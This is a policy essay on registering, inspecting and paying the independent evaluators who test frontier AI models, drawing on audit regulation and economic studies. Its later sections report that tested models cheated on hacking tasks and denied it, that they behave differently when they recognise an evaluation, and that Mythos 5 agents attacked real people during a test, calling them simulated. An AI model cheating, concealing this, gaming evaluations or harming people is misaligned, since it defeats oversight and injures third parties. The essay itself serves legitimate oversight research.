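A registered auditor assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. Tamarack's chemistry tests measure what a model can do, so they probably aren't covered AI audits, even when a developer uses the results to choose its safeguards. The August 26 amendment to SB 813 made this narrower reading more likely. The bill's previous version defined an audit as a check on whether the AI system or model itself met the safety, reliability and other minimum requirements of state law.

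Anthropic, which supported both laws, made the same distinction in its letter on SB 813. It wrote that audits assess internal controls, while IVOs have the expertise to assess the models themselves. On that reading, the compulsory scheme applies to compliance audits and the voluntary one to tests for catastrophic risks.

SB 813 is unclear about whether a laboratory that only does testing can register as an IVO. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, so such a laboratory would not fit the definition. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register with the agency, which suggests that the legislature wanted to admit testing laboratories. GovOps should confirm in its criteria that they can register.

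Both laws also define an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. A developer's own safety team does not, so it cannot join the registry or become an IVO.

**How AB 1405 would probably apply to different kinds of work**

| Work | Registration needed from 2029? |
|---|---|
| An outside firm checks whether a large developer followed its published framework | Yes, because state law requires the developer to comply with the framework |
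| An outside nonprofit measures whether a model can help make a chemical weapon | Probably not: it tests the model rather than the company's controls |
| An outside team tries to defeat safeguards that the developer's framework promises | Unclear: the safeguards may count as controls needed to comply with state law |
| A developer's own team tests a model for dangerous abilities | No |
| A developer's own compliance staff check whether it followed its framework | Probably not, though the ban refers to any "person" who conducts a covered audit |
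| A university researcher tests a public model without a client | Probably not |

The entry on compliance staff shows a drafting problem. Because the ban is not limited to people working for a third party, a strict reading would make it illegal for a company to audit its own controls without registering, but only outsiders can register. The legislature probably did not intend this, and GovOps could rule out that reading in a regulation.

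The start date is also awkward. GovOps begins issuing registration numbers on January 1, 2029, the same day the ban begins, so it would need to accept applications in 2028 for auditors to continue working without a break. Illinois will already require audits of large frontier developers in 2028, a year before California has a list of registered auditors.

### Is it too early?

The Business Software Alliance argued that California was regulating evaluators before deciding which AI systems needed independent verification. Evaluation methods are still developing, and an official designation might favour some before anyone knows which are best. Customers and courts might also trust a designated evaluator more than its record deserved. The group wanted California to rely on international standards and existing accreditation instead.

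Supporters of the laws could reply that industry had previously argued the opposite. In an earlier letter, quoted by CalMatters, the same group opposed compulsory AI audits for private companies, partly because auditors had no robust framework governing their professional conduct. A register with rules on independence is a start on such a framework.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that legislators had repeatedly proposed independent audits in AI bills but had not enacted any. An earlier version of the frontier transparency law, for example, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could do audits and how to hold auditors accountable. Lawmakers will neither require audits nor regulate auditors if they put off the requirement until there are good auditors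 and put off regulation until audits are required.

In 2025, the staff of the same committee had replied to the charge of immaturity by pointing to firms that already audited AI. Most of these firms had emerged in response to a New York City law that requires audits of hiring software. Their existence shows that a legal requirement can create a market for audits, but checking hiring software for bias is poor preparation for judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

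The alliance's objection is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the scheme's quality than of its timing. Developers are hiring evaluators anyway, and a simple register would at least require those doing compliance audits to identify themselves and keep their evidence. An official mark of expertise needs more care. SB 813 already requires GovOps to follow existing professional standards where practicable, so GovOps could require accreditation for laboratory management and add its own practical test of elicitation.

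The group's concern about lawsuits also remains. A court can consider an audit done to a standard "identified" under SB 813, but the law doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how. A developer could choose an easy standard, pass the audit, and present the result to a jury as evidence that it took care. To prevent this, GovOps would have to publish a list of the standards that qualify and the kinds of AI system each one suits.

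## Inspecting an evaluator's methods

A register shows who does the testing. To learn whether the results are any good, someone has to open the evaluator's files.

Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary nonprofit that tests for chemical risks, examines a new model before its release. It gives the model a harmless planning task that stands in for one difficult step in making a chemical weapon. The model fails all 50 attempts, and Tamarack reports that the model "cannot provide meaningful help" with that step. Months later, an inspector from an oversight body asks for the file on the test.

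Two guides contain most of the standards the inspector could apply. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's testers worked in their first year. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes what the company has learned from letting outsiders test its models. Neither guide is binding, and OpenAI has an interest in how others test its products. But its advice is stricter than that interest would suggest, because following most of it would raise models' scores for dangerous abilities.

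### The claim and the tasks

The inspector first needs to know what the evaluation was meant to establish. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim. To show what a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably put together. To show that one model outperforms another, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. To show that safeguards will hold, it should attack them as hard as the relevant adversary could.

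If Tamarack tested the model with the same fixed setup that it uses to rank every model, its result supports a ranking but gives little support to its claim that the model couldn't do something. OpenAI's guide doesn't cover claims about a model's tendencies, such as deception, so an inspector would have less guidance when examining an evaluator like Apollo Research.

UK AISI aims to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold. The inspector should find out when Tamarack did this, because an evaluator that picks its threshold after seeing the score can make almost any result look reassuring.

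An evaluator's test tasks have to match the danger being assessed. UK AISI starts by mapping the paths from a model's abilities to real harm, then writes tests for the abilities on those paths. If the concern is inexperienced attackers, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and evaluators can take them from recordings of beginners using AI. The institute also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the rest. Tamarack's finding covers only the one step it tested.

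A score of zero could also mean that the task was impossible, as many tasks in the ExploitGym hacking test were. Tamarack should be able to produce a record of a qualified chemist completing the task with the same materials the model had. Without that record, the 50 failures may be evidence about the task instead of the model.

Contamination causes the opposite error, where a model scores well because it saw the questions in training or can look up the answers. Keeping the questions private helps, but a developer could still record them when the evaluator sends them to the model. UK AISI therefore wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests, and the inspector should check whether Tamarack got the same guarantee.

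### Elicitation

Much of a model's performance depends on its "harness", the software that gives it tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. Performance also depends on the token budget, which limits how much text the model can process. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the limit on a set of hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a score that is still rising in this way as a lower bound.

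The inspector can ask whether the success rate had levelled off when Tamarack stopped, which nobody can know if Tamarack tried only one budget. The inspector could also rerun ten of the attempts with ten times the budget, and a single success would show that "cannot" was wrong.

To elicit a model's capabilities, UK AISI improves the prompts and tools, trains the model further on the subject, and removes safeguards. It says it is still far from being able to claim that it reaches the highest performance a determined user might get. Elicitation can inflate a score if testers tune their methods on questions they later use for the test, so the institute keeps the two sets of questions separate.

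Refusals are easier to check. A model that refuses to answer may still have the ability. If 20 of the 50 transcripts contain refusals, Tamarack tested that ability in only 30.

Stronger elicitation makes a test more dangerous, so the inspector should also check containment. During a hacking evaluation in July, AI agents that UK AISI had given internet access acted against real people outside the task. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that it then tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed their design before resuming most of its work about two months later. A nonprofit with 12 staff could make the same mistake as this well-funded government institute.

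### Which model, and for how long

The file should identify the exact model Tamarack tested and the safeguards that were on at the time. OpenAI (2026) says safeguards are deliberately lowered in some outside hacking tests to measure what a model can do, so a reader needs to know which setup produced the score.

UK AISI says evaluators need the version of the model that will be released and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests. They also need to switch safeguards on and off, give the model extra training, and talk to the developer's own testers before and during the work. If Tamarack asked for these and the developer refused, Tamarack isn't at fault, but it should disclose the refusal in its report.

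What an evaluator can justifiably conclude depends on how much time it had. UK AISI sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and the institute has low confidence that they capture a model's full capabilities. Adding manual elicitation and some expert probing takes one to two weeks. Full expert testing, sometimes with trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. METR had 10 business days with each of the two Anthropic models it reviewed this autumn, too little for the third tier. If Tamarack had a week, the inspector should expect a modest conclusion.

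### Scoring

Evaluators often use another AI model to grade answers against an expert's marking scheme. UK AISI calibrates these graders against scores from human experts. The inspector would ask for the comparison between the graders' scores and the experts' scores, and then read some transcripts.

Evaluators need to review a model's successful attempts because models cheat. In July, UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Excluding successes achieved by cheating can change the results substantially. OpenAI notes that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the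 tests.

If the score is zero, the inspector should read failed attempts instead, looking for successes that the grader missed. Partial progress is also informative. UK AISI recommends splitting hard tasks into stages and crediting each, so that an evaluator can see how close a model is to a threshold it hasn't crossed. In Tamarack's report, a model that completed four of five stages every time would score zero, as would one that never got past the first.

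### What 50 failures can show

Suppose the inspector finds nothing wrong so far. How much do 50 failures prove?

If the model's true success rate is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing every time is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. At any higher rate, the model would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians therefore call 5.8% the 95% upper bound. (Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

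An attacker can try more than once. At a 5.8% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰, or about 45%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but Tamarack's test can't rule out a model that would help nearly half of the people who tried ten times.

Any fault the inspector finds weakens the result further. If 20 of the attempts were refusals, the upper bound rises to 9.5%. If the grader misses one real success in five, the bound is 5.8% divided by 0.8, or 7.3%. The attempts may also not be independent. If Tamarack made five attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always repeated its first result on a task, the 50 attempts count as only ten trials.

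**What a score of zero supports, at 95% confidence**

| What the file shows | Highest success rate the result allows | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sound, independent attempts | 5.8% | 45% |
| 50 attempts, with a grader that misses one success in five | 7.3% | 53% |
| 50 attempts, of which 20 were refusals | 9.5% | 63% |
| Five identical results on each of ten tasks | 26% | 95% |
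| 300 sound, independent attempts | 1.0% | 10% |

More attempts narrow the range but don't fix a poor test. Three hundred failures with weak elicitation show only that the model usually fails under weak elicitation. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the attempts. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, since a low success rate is still a concern if the people one is worried about can afford repeated attempts.

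### Records and the wording of the conclusion

The inspector would want to see the evaluation plan as well as the stored prompts, settings and transcripts. Before UK AISI gets access to a model, it documents, reviews and approves its methods, its scoring rules and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline finding it expects. It settles on the final prompts only after the testers have had time to experiment with the model.

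The inspector can compare Tamarack's plan with what it did. Departures from the plan are acceptable if Tamarack gave reasons at the time. If Tamarack planned 80 attempts and reported 50, that is more suspicious, and the inspector should ask for the other 30.

The last check is whether the conclusion fits the evidence. The claim that a model "cannot provide meaningful help" goes further than the evidence supports. A sound conclusion would be that the model failed all 50 attempts at one task, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%. It would also include the tools, the budget and whether performance was still improving when testing ended. OpenAI wants reports to include the claim, the test content, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the error checks, subject to security and confidentiality.

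The report should also name the changes that would make the finding lapse, such as retraining the model or connecting it to new tools. Brundage and colleagues say audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

### How much the evaluator took on trust

An evaluator that checks what the developer told it deserves more confidence than one that follows the same procedure without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which can be used to state this difference.

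Tamarack's chemistry test belongs at AAL-1, where an evaluator can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 requires a broader view, which could include examining training processes, the use of computing power and governance records, and interviewing staff. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic this autumn were a step in that direction, but they covered only one subject. Brundage and colleagues want research and pilot projects to make the top two levels possible.

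An inspector could use the levels to decide what to expect in an evaluator's file. At AAL-1, Tamarack could accept the developer's word about which model it was testing, as long as its report said it had done so. At AAL-2, the file should contain supporting evidence, such as the developer's deployment records. The inspector should also check that the evaluation meets its stated level, since evaluators that grade their own work will be tempted to claim a higher level than they reached.

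### How many files to open

Examining one file this closely takes time, so the oversight body has to decide how many to read. If 10% of an evaluator's files contain a serious defect, an inspector who picks ten at random will find at least one defective file 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Picking 29 raises this to about 95%. But if only 2% of the files are defective, an inspector who picks 29 will miss them all more often than not.

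These figures assume a large archive. A small evaluator might have 40 files, four of them defective. An inspector who sampled ten files would find at least one defective file 70% of the time, and one who sampled 20 would do so 95% of the time. An oversight body could review every important evaluation of frontier models, so sampling there would be most useful for choosing transcripts within each file.

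The body will also want to pick some files because they look risky, such as those where a model narrowly passed. This finds more faults for the same effort, but the proportion of bad files in a risky selection is weak evidence about the rest. The body should therefore publish separate totals for these files and its other sample.

### What inspectors find in accounting

The PCAOB, which oversees American company auditors, chooses most of the audits it inspects by risk and some at random, according to Flook, a reporter for Checkpoint News. The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence for it.

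The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to contest it, and the board can revise the findings before publishing them. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. In September the PCAOB (2026) published parts of two older reports for this reason. An AI body could copy the arrangement for faults in an evaluator's management, but a year is too long to keep a fault confidential if it affects results about current models.

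Inspectors still find many faults in audits, according to figures from Flook, Thomson Reuters, Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

**Share of inspected audits with deficiencies**

| Auditors | Previous year | Latest year | Source for latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
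| Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the "Big Four") | 20% (2024) | 8% (2025) | Flook |
| BDO and Grant Thornton | – | 34% and 33% (2025) | Flook |
| Eight mid-sized firms | – | About half (2024) | Bloomberg Law |
| All firms inspected | 46% (2023) | 39% (2024) | Thomson Reuters |
| Auditors of brokerages | Over 75% (2024) | 66% (2025) | Bloomberg Tax |

A deficiency doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte, where it found deficiencies in three of 64 audits. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the profession, adds that the inspected audits may not be typical of a firm's work and that results may not be comparable between firms or years.

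The sudden improvement in the Big Four's inspection results has raised doubts about the inspectors. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, sets out these doubts in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the deficiency rate in 2025 would have been about 17%, or 14% if 2022 is left out. By Kramer's calculation, chance alone would produce a fall as large as the one from 20% to 8% about once in 14,000 times. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

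Kramer suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, removed findings that the staff had proposed. The Commission had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The four reports had all carried the same date the year before, but this time their dates were spread over nine weeks, as might happen if some firms had contested their drafts. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. There is also some evidence against it, since the Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters. In October the PCAOB reported that audit quality had continued to improve in 2025, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

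Outsiders can't settle the question because they never see the drafts. An AI oversight body could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings its inspectors proposed, how many it kept and why it deleted each of the others. It should also state which officials recused themselves because they had worked for the evaluator under inspection. Kramer could find no such statement about the former EY staff who now hold senior posts at both regulators.

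### Did inspection make audits better?

Deficiency rates are poor evidence that inspection works, because inspectors decide what counts as a deficiency. According to a survey of national regulators described in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, the share of inspected audits abroad with at least one finding has risen since 2022 but is still lower than in 2014, when the survey began. Either trend could reflect a change in the audits or in how inspectors judge them.

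Researchers have therefore looked for effects outside the inspection reports. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) studies auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. It compares those in countries that admitted American inspectors with those in countries that did not. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. But audits in the countries that admitted inspectors may have been improving for other reasons at the same time.

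In a 2017 paper on audits of financial controls, DeFond and Lennox compared each audit firm with itself over time. When inspectors reported more faults in a firm's work, the firm later judged more clients' controls inadequate, including at clients whose accounts did contain errors. It also charged higher fees, which suggests it did more work. This is good evidence that auditors respond to criticism, though only for one kind of audit.

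Two papers from 2020 studied how investors respond to inspections of auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used the staggered start of the American inspections and found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news afterwards, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. Shroff studied companies outside the United States whose auditors came under PCAOB inspection because of other clients. After an inspection, these companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. Both results concern investors' trust in inspected auditors, which can be misplaced.

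None of these studies was a randomised experiment, but they use different comparisons and reach similar conclusions. The first also suggests that even the possibility of an inspection improves auditors' work, which is encouraging for a small oversight body. Such research will be harder to repeat in AI, which has few developers to compare and few chances to discover that an evaluation was wrong.

### Is the science too young to inspect?

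Some evaluators share Gadinis's worry that inspectors would have no settled standards to apply. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that no hard standard defines sufficient testing or an adequate safety score. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said that in every project she has to help the client define what "good" means. UK AISI considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. On this view, inspectors would either penalize evaluators for reasonable disagreement or turn today's weak methods into fixed rules.

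The objection is right about certifying models, but most of the inspector's findings in Tamarack's file didn't depend on settled science. Anyone can see that a refusal isn't a failed attempt, that 30 planned attempts are missing and that 50 failures aren't enough to support "cannot". Similarly, the PCAOB mainly tests whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion, without deciding whether the accounts were wrong. An oversight body could begin by inspecting process and add technical requirements as researchers agree on them.

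Chowdhury suggests that a standard could avoid locking in particular methods by specifying what an evaluation has to accomplish and letting the evaluator choose the test. For elicitation, the standard might require evidence that more effort would not have changed the result, whatever tools the evaluator used.

However, an official inspection of an evaluator's process could make a weak but well-documented test look better than it is. The body should therefore rerun some tests and say in its reports what it examined. If two competent evaluators got very different results from the same model, the body could publish the disagreement without deciding who was right, which would be more useful to a developer or a minister than a report that either one had passed inspection.

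### Models that suspect a test

Some uncertainty would remain even if Tamarack did everything well, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the newest models often recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute also reports that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

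A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. These figures don't show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) says that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of this.

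A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, describes giving models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, took the shortcut 34% of the time. When the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and the author calls the findings very tentative.

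Evaluators and developers can see the same behaviour and disagree about its cause. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test. Newer models behaved better in similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether this improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

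An inspector can at least check that the evaluator looked for the problem and reported it. Apollo did both with GPT-5.5, in a test described by OpenAI. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release, which would give it a reason to underperform. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but it showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. Apollo published both findings.

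The inspector should be wary of evaluators who explain away a model's bad behaviour. In the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it attacked were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its justifications were invalid and that it frequently attacked even where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model says about being in a simulation.

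Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight if the model probably recognised the test. An evaluator can report that the model acted honestly and probably recognised the test, but this doesn't justify reporting that the model is honest. An inspector should send back any report containing that claim.

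## Deciding who chooses and pays the evaluator

Inspection can expose a lenient report, but it doesn't remove the reasons for writing one. The main reason is that developers usually pick their own evaluators and can pick different ones next year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways outsiders now get to test a frontier model. The company either invites them or commissions and pays them, and in both cases it controls the terms. Two of the paper's four authors work for Humane Intelligence, which sells evaluations, but competitors and critics describe the market the same way.

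More of these arrangements are coming, since leading developers have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that their deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The developers will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due.

### When leniency pays

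Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary nonprofit with 12 staff, expects to earn $10 million from one developer over the next few years. It then finds a problem that would delay the developer's new model. If Tamarack reports the problem plainly, there is a 50% chance that the developer will never hire it again, so reporting plainly has an expected cost of $5 million. If Tamarack plays the problem down, it keeps the client, but there is a 10% chance that the oversight body will find out and punish it.

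Let *F* be the future fees, *q* the chance of losing them after a strict report, *p* the chance of detection and *S* the sanction. Leniency pays whenever

*p* × *S* < *q* × *F*

With these figures, 0.1 × *S* has to exceed $5 million, so only a sanction above $50 million would make honesty the better choice.

Tamarack could never pay that. If the most it can lose is $8 million, counting its savings and its right to work, the body would have to catch more than 62.5% of lenient reports to deter it. Higher fines therefore soon stop deterring small evaluators, and an overseer has to raise the chance of detection or reduce the developer's power to punish them for honest reports.

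**Sanction needed to deter leniency, with $10 million of future fees at stake**

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the fees after a strict report | Chance of detection | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, few inspections | 50% | 10% | $50 million |
| Developer chooses, many inspections | 50% | 50% | $10 million |
| Oversight body chooses, few inspections | 5% | 10% | $5 million |
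| Oversight body chooses, many inspections | 5% | 50% | $1 million |

"Fees" can stand for anything the developer might withdraw. METR takes no payment from developers, but it needs their invitations.

The model also assumes that evaluators are lenient on purpose. Some psychologists think auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even when they try. Sanctions won't deter a bias that evaluators haven't noticed, which is a reason to change who hires them as well as how heavily the body punishes them.

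### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing these incentives works comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800. But plants and auditors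 said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
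- **Central payment.** A common pool, raised for the study, paid every auditor a flat $900. This covered the work and left a small profit. Plants outside the new system paid about $480 on average.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter got $700.

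The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges re-checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

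Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from using better auditors. The improvement was incomplete, because readings still clustered suspiciously below the limit.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

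The regulator's enforcement record probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on them. If nobody acted on the reports, an AI overseer could make evaluators more truthful without making models safer.

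Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

Gujarat adopted part of the system across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditors can influence the choice, and that plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the on-site re-checks were still not in place four years later. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take the higher fee, skip the measurements and accept a side payment from the plant.

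### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. A legislature that copied only central payment, for example, could not cite the Gujarat experiment as proof that central payment works on its own.

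Re-checking is harder in AI. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment as the auditors, so a large discrepancy usually meant that the auditor was wrong. But two competent AI evaluators can test the same model and honestly disagree. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching the inspector's result, they would try to guess the inspector's methods, and an evaluator that found a danger the inspector had missed would lose its bonus. An AI oversight body should re-run tests to detect missing or careless work, but it shouldn't base pay on how closely the results match.

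The markets also differ in size. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms for hundreds of plants, and each visit took about a day. In AI, only two or three evaluators may be able to test for a particular risk, and they need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the auditors need time to learn about a client.

### What credit ratings show

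Companies that sell bonds pay agencies such as S&P and Moody's to rate how likely they are to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's started charging the companies in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to isolate the effect of who pays. While only Moody's charged the companies, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

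Paying clients may also share more private information, so some of the higher ratings could have been better informed. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) fits less well with that explanation. It studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls, so a downgrade costs the agency's client a known amount. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by about a quarter, and the agencies favoured their most profitable clients most.

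This behaviour continued after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015. The settlements evidently did little to discourage leniency in another kind of rating, perhaps because the agencies didn't expect anyone to catch it.

The banks that made these loans charged extra for the conflict of interest, but the funds that bought the loans later mostly did not. Similarly, a large AI customer with its own testers might give less weight to an evaluation that the developer had paid for, while a hospital or school would probably accept it without question.

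Changing who pays doesn't guarantee better work. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three credit rating agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) argues that an agency paid by investors can still inflate its ratings because of its relationship with the regulator. Other factors also matter, including an agency's skill and how it is supervised.

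### Rules on fees, rotation and jobs

The mildest remedy lets developers keep choosing and paying evaluators, but bans fees that depend on the result. Most of the American laws and bills include this rule, and SB 813 also permits charging developers market rates. The rule costs little to implement and nobody objects to it, but it doesn't address the problem in the model, where Tamarack gets this year's fee whatever it reports but worries about losing the next contract.

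The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further. It says evaluators working inside frontier companies should have full editorial control, should not be owned or governed by such companies, and should have no other significant business with them. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make a lenient evaluator easier to spot.

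Evidence from India supports the condition on other business. *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) found that credit-rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. Those companies defaulted more often, and both effects grew with the amount paid. Large consultancies would struggle to meet the condition. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice, and Accenture had already formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients.

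Another option is to limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues consider limits of 10% and 15%, but doubt that frontier evaluators could meet them. Even if all its clients paid equally, an evaluator would need ten to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. The limits would favour large firms with plenty of unrelated work, which are also the most likely to sell developers something else. Publishing each client's share of an evaluator's income would be more realistic.

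*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes rotating evaluators after a set period so that none grows too close to a developer. The best objection is that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Rotation also leaves evaluators with an incentive to be lenient. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, but this failed to prevent corruption because they could use a reputation for leniency to win work at other plants.

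Three former SEC chairs urged the US Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but the Sarbanes–Oxley Act required only that the partner in charge of the audit change every five years. An AI law could similarly require a new lead evaluator every two or three years while letting the same evaluation organisation stay on and keep what it had learned.

Employment bans address an evaluator's hopes of a job at the developer, which can matter more to an individual than the fees their employer earns, but they also shrink the pool of talent. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier developers, and Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees often can't sell theirs immediately. A total ban on shareholders would exclude some of the people best able to find faults. Barring them only from evaluations of the company whose shares they own and its direct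 competitors would be more practical, although in so small an industry that could still rule out most of the work.

### Letting the oversight body choose

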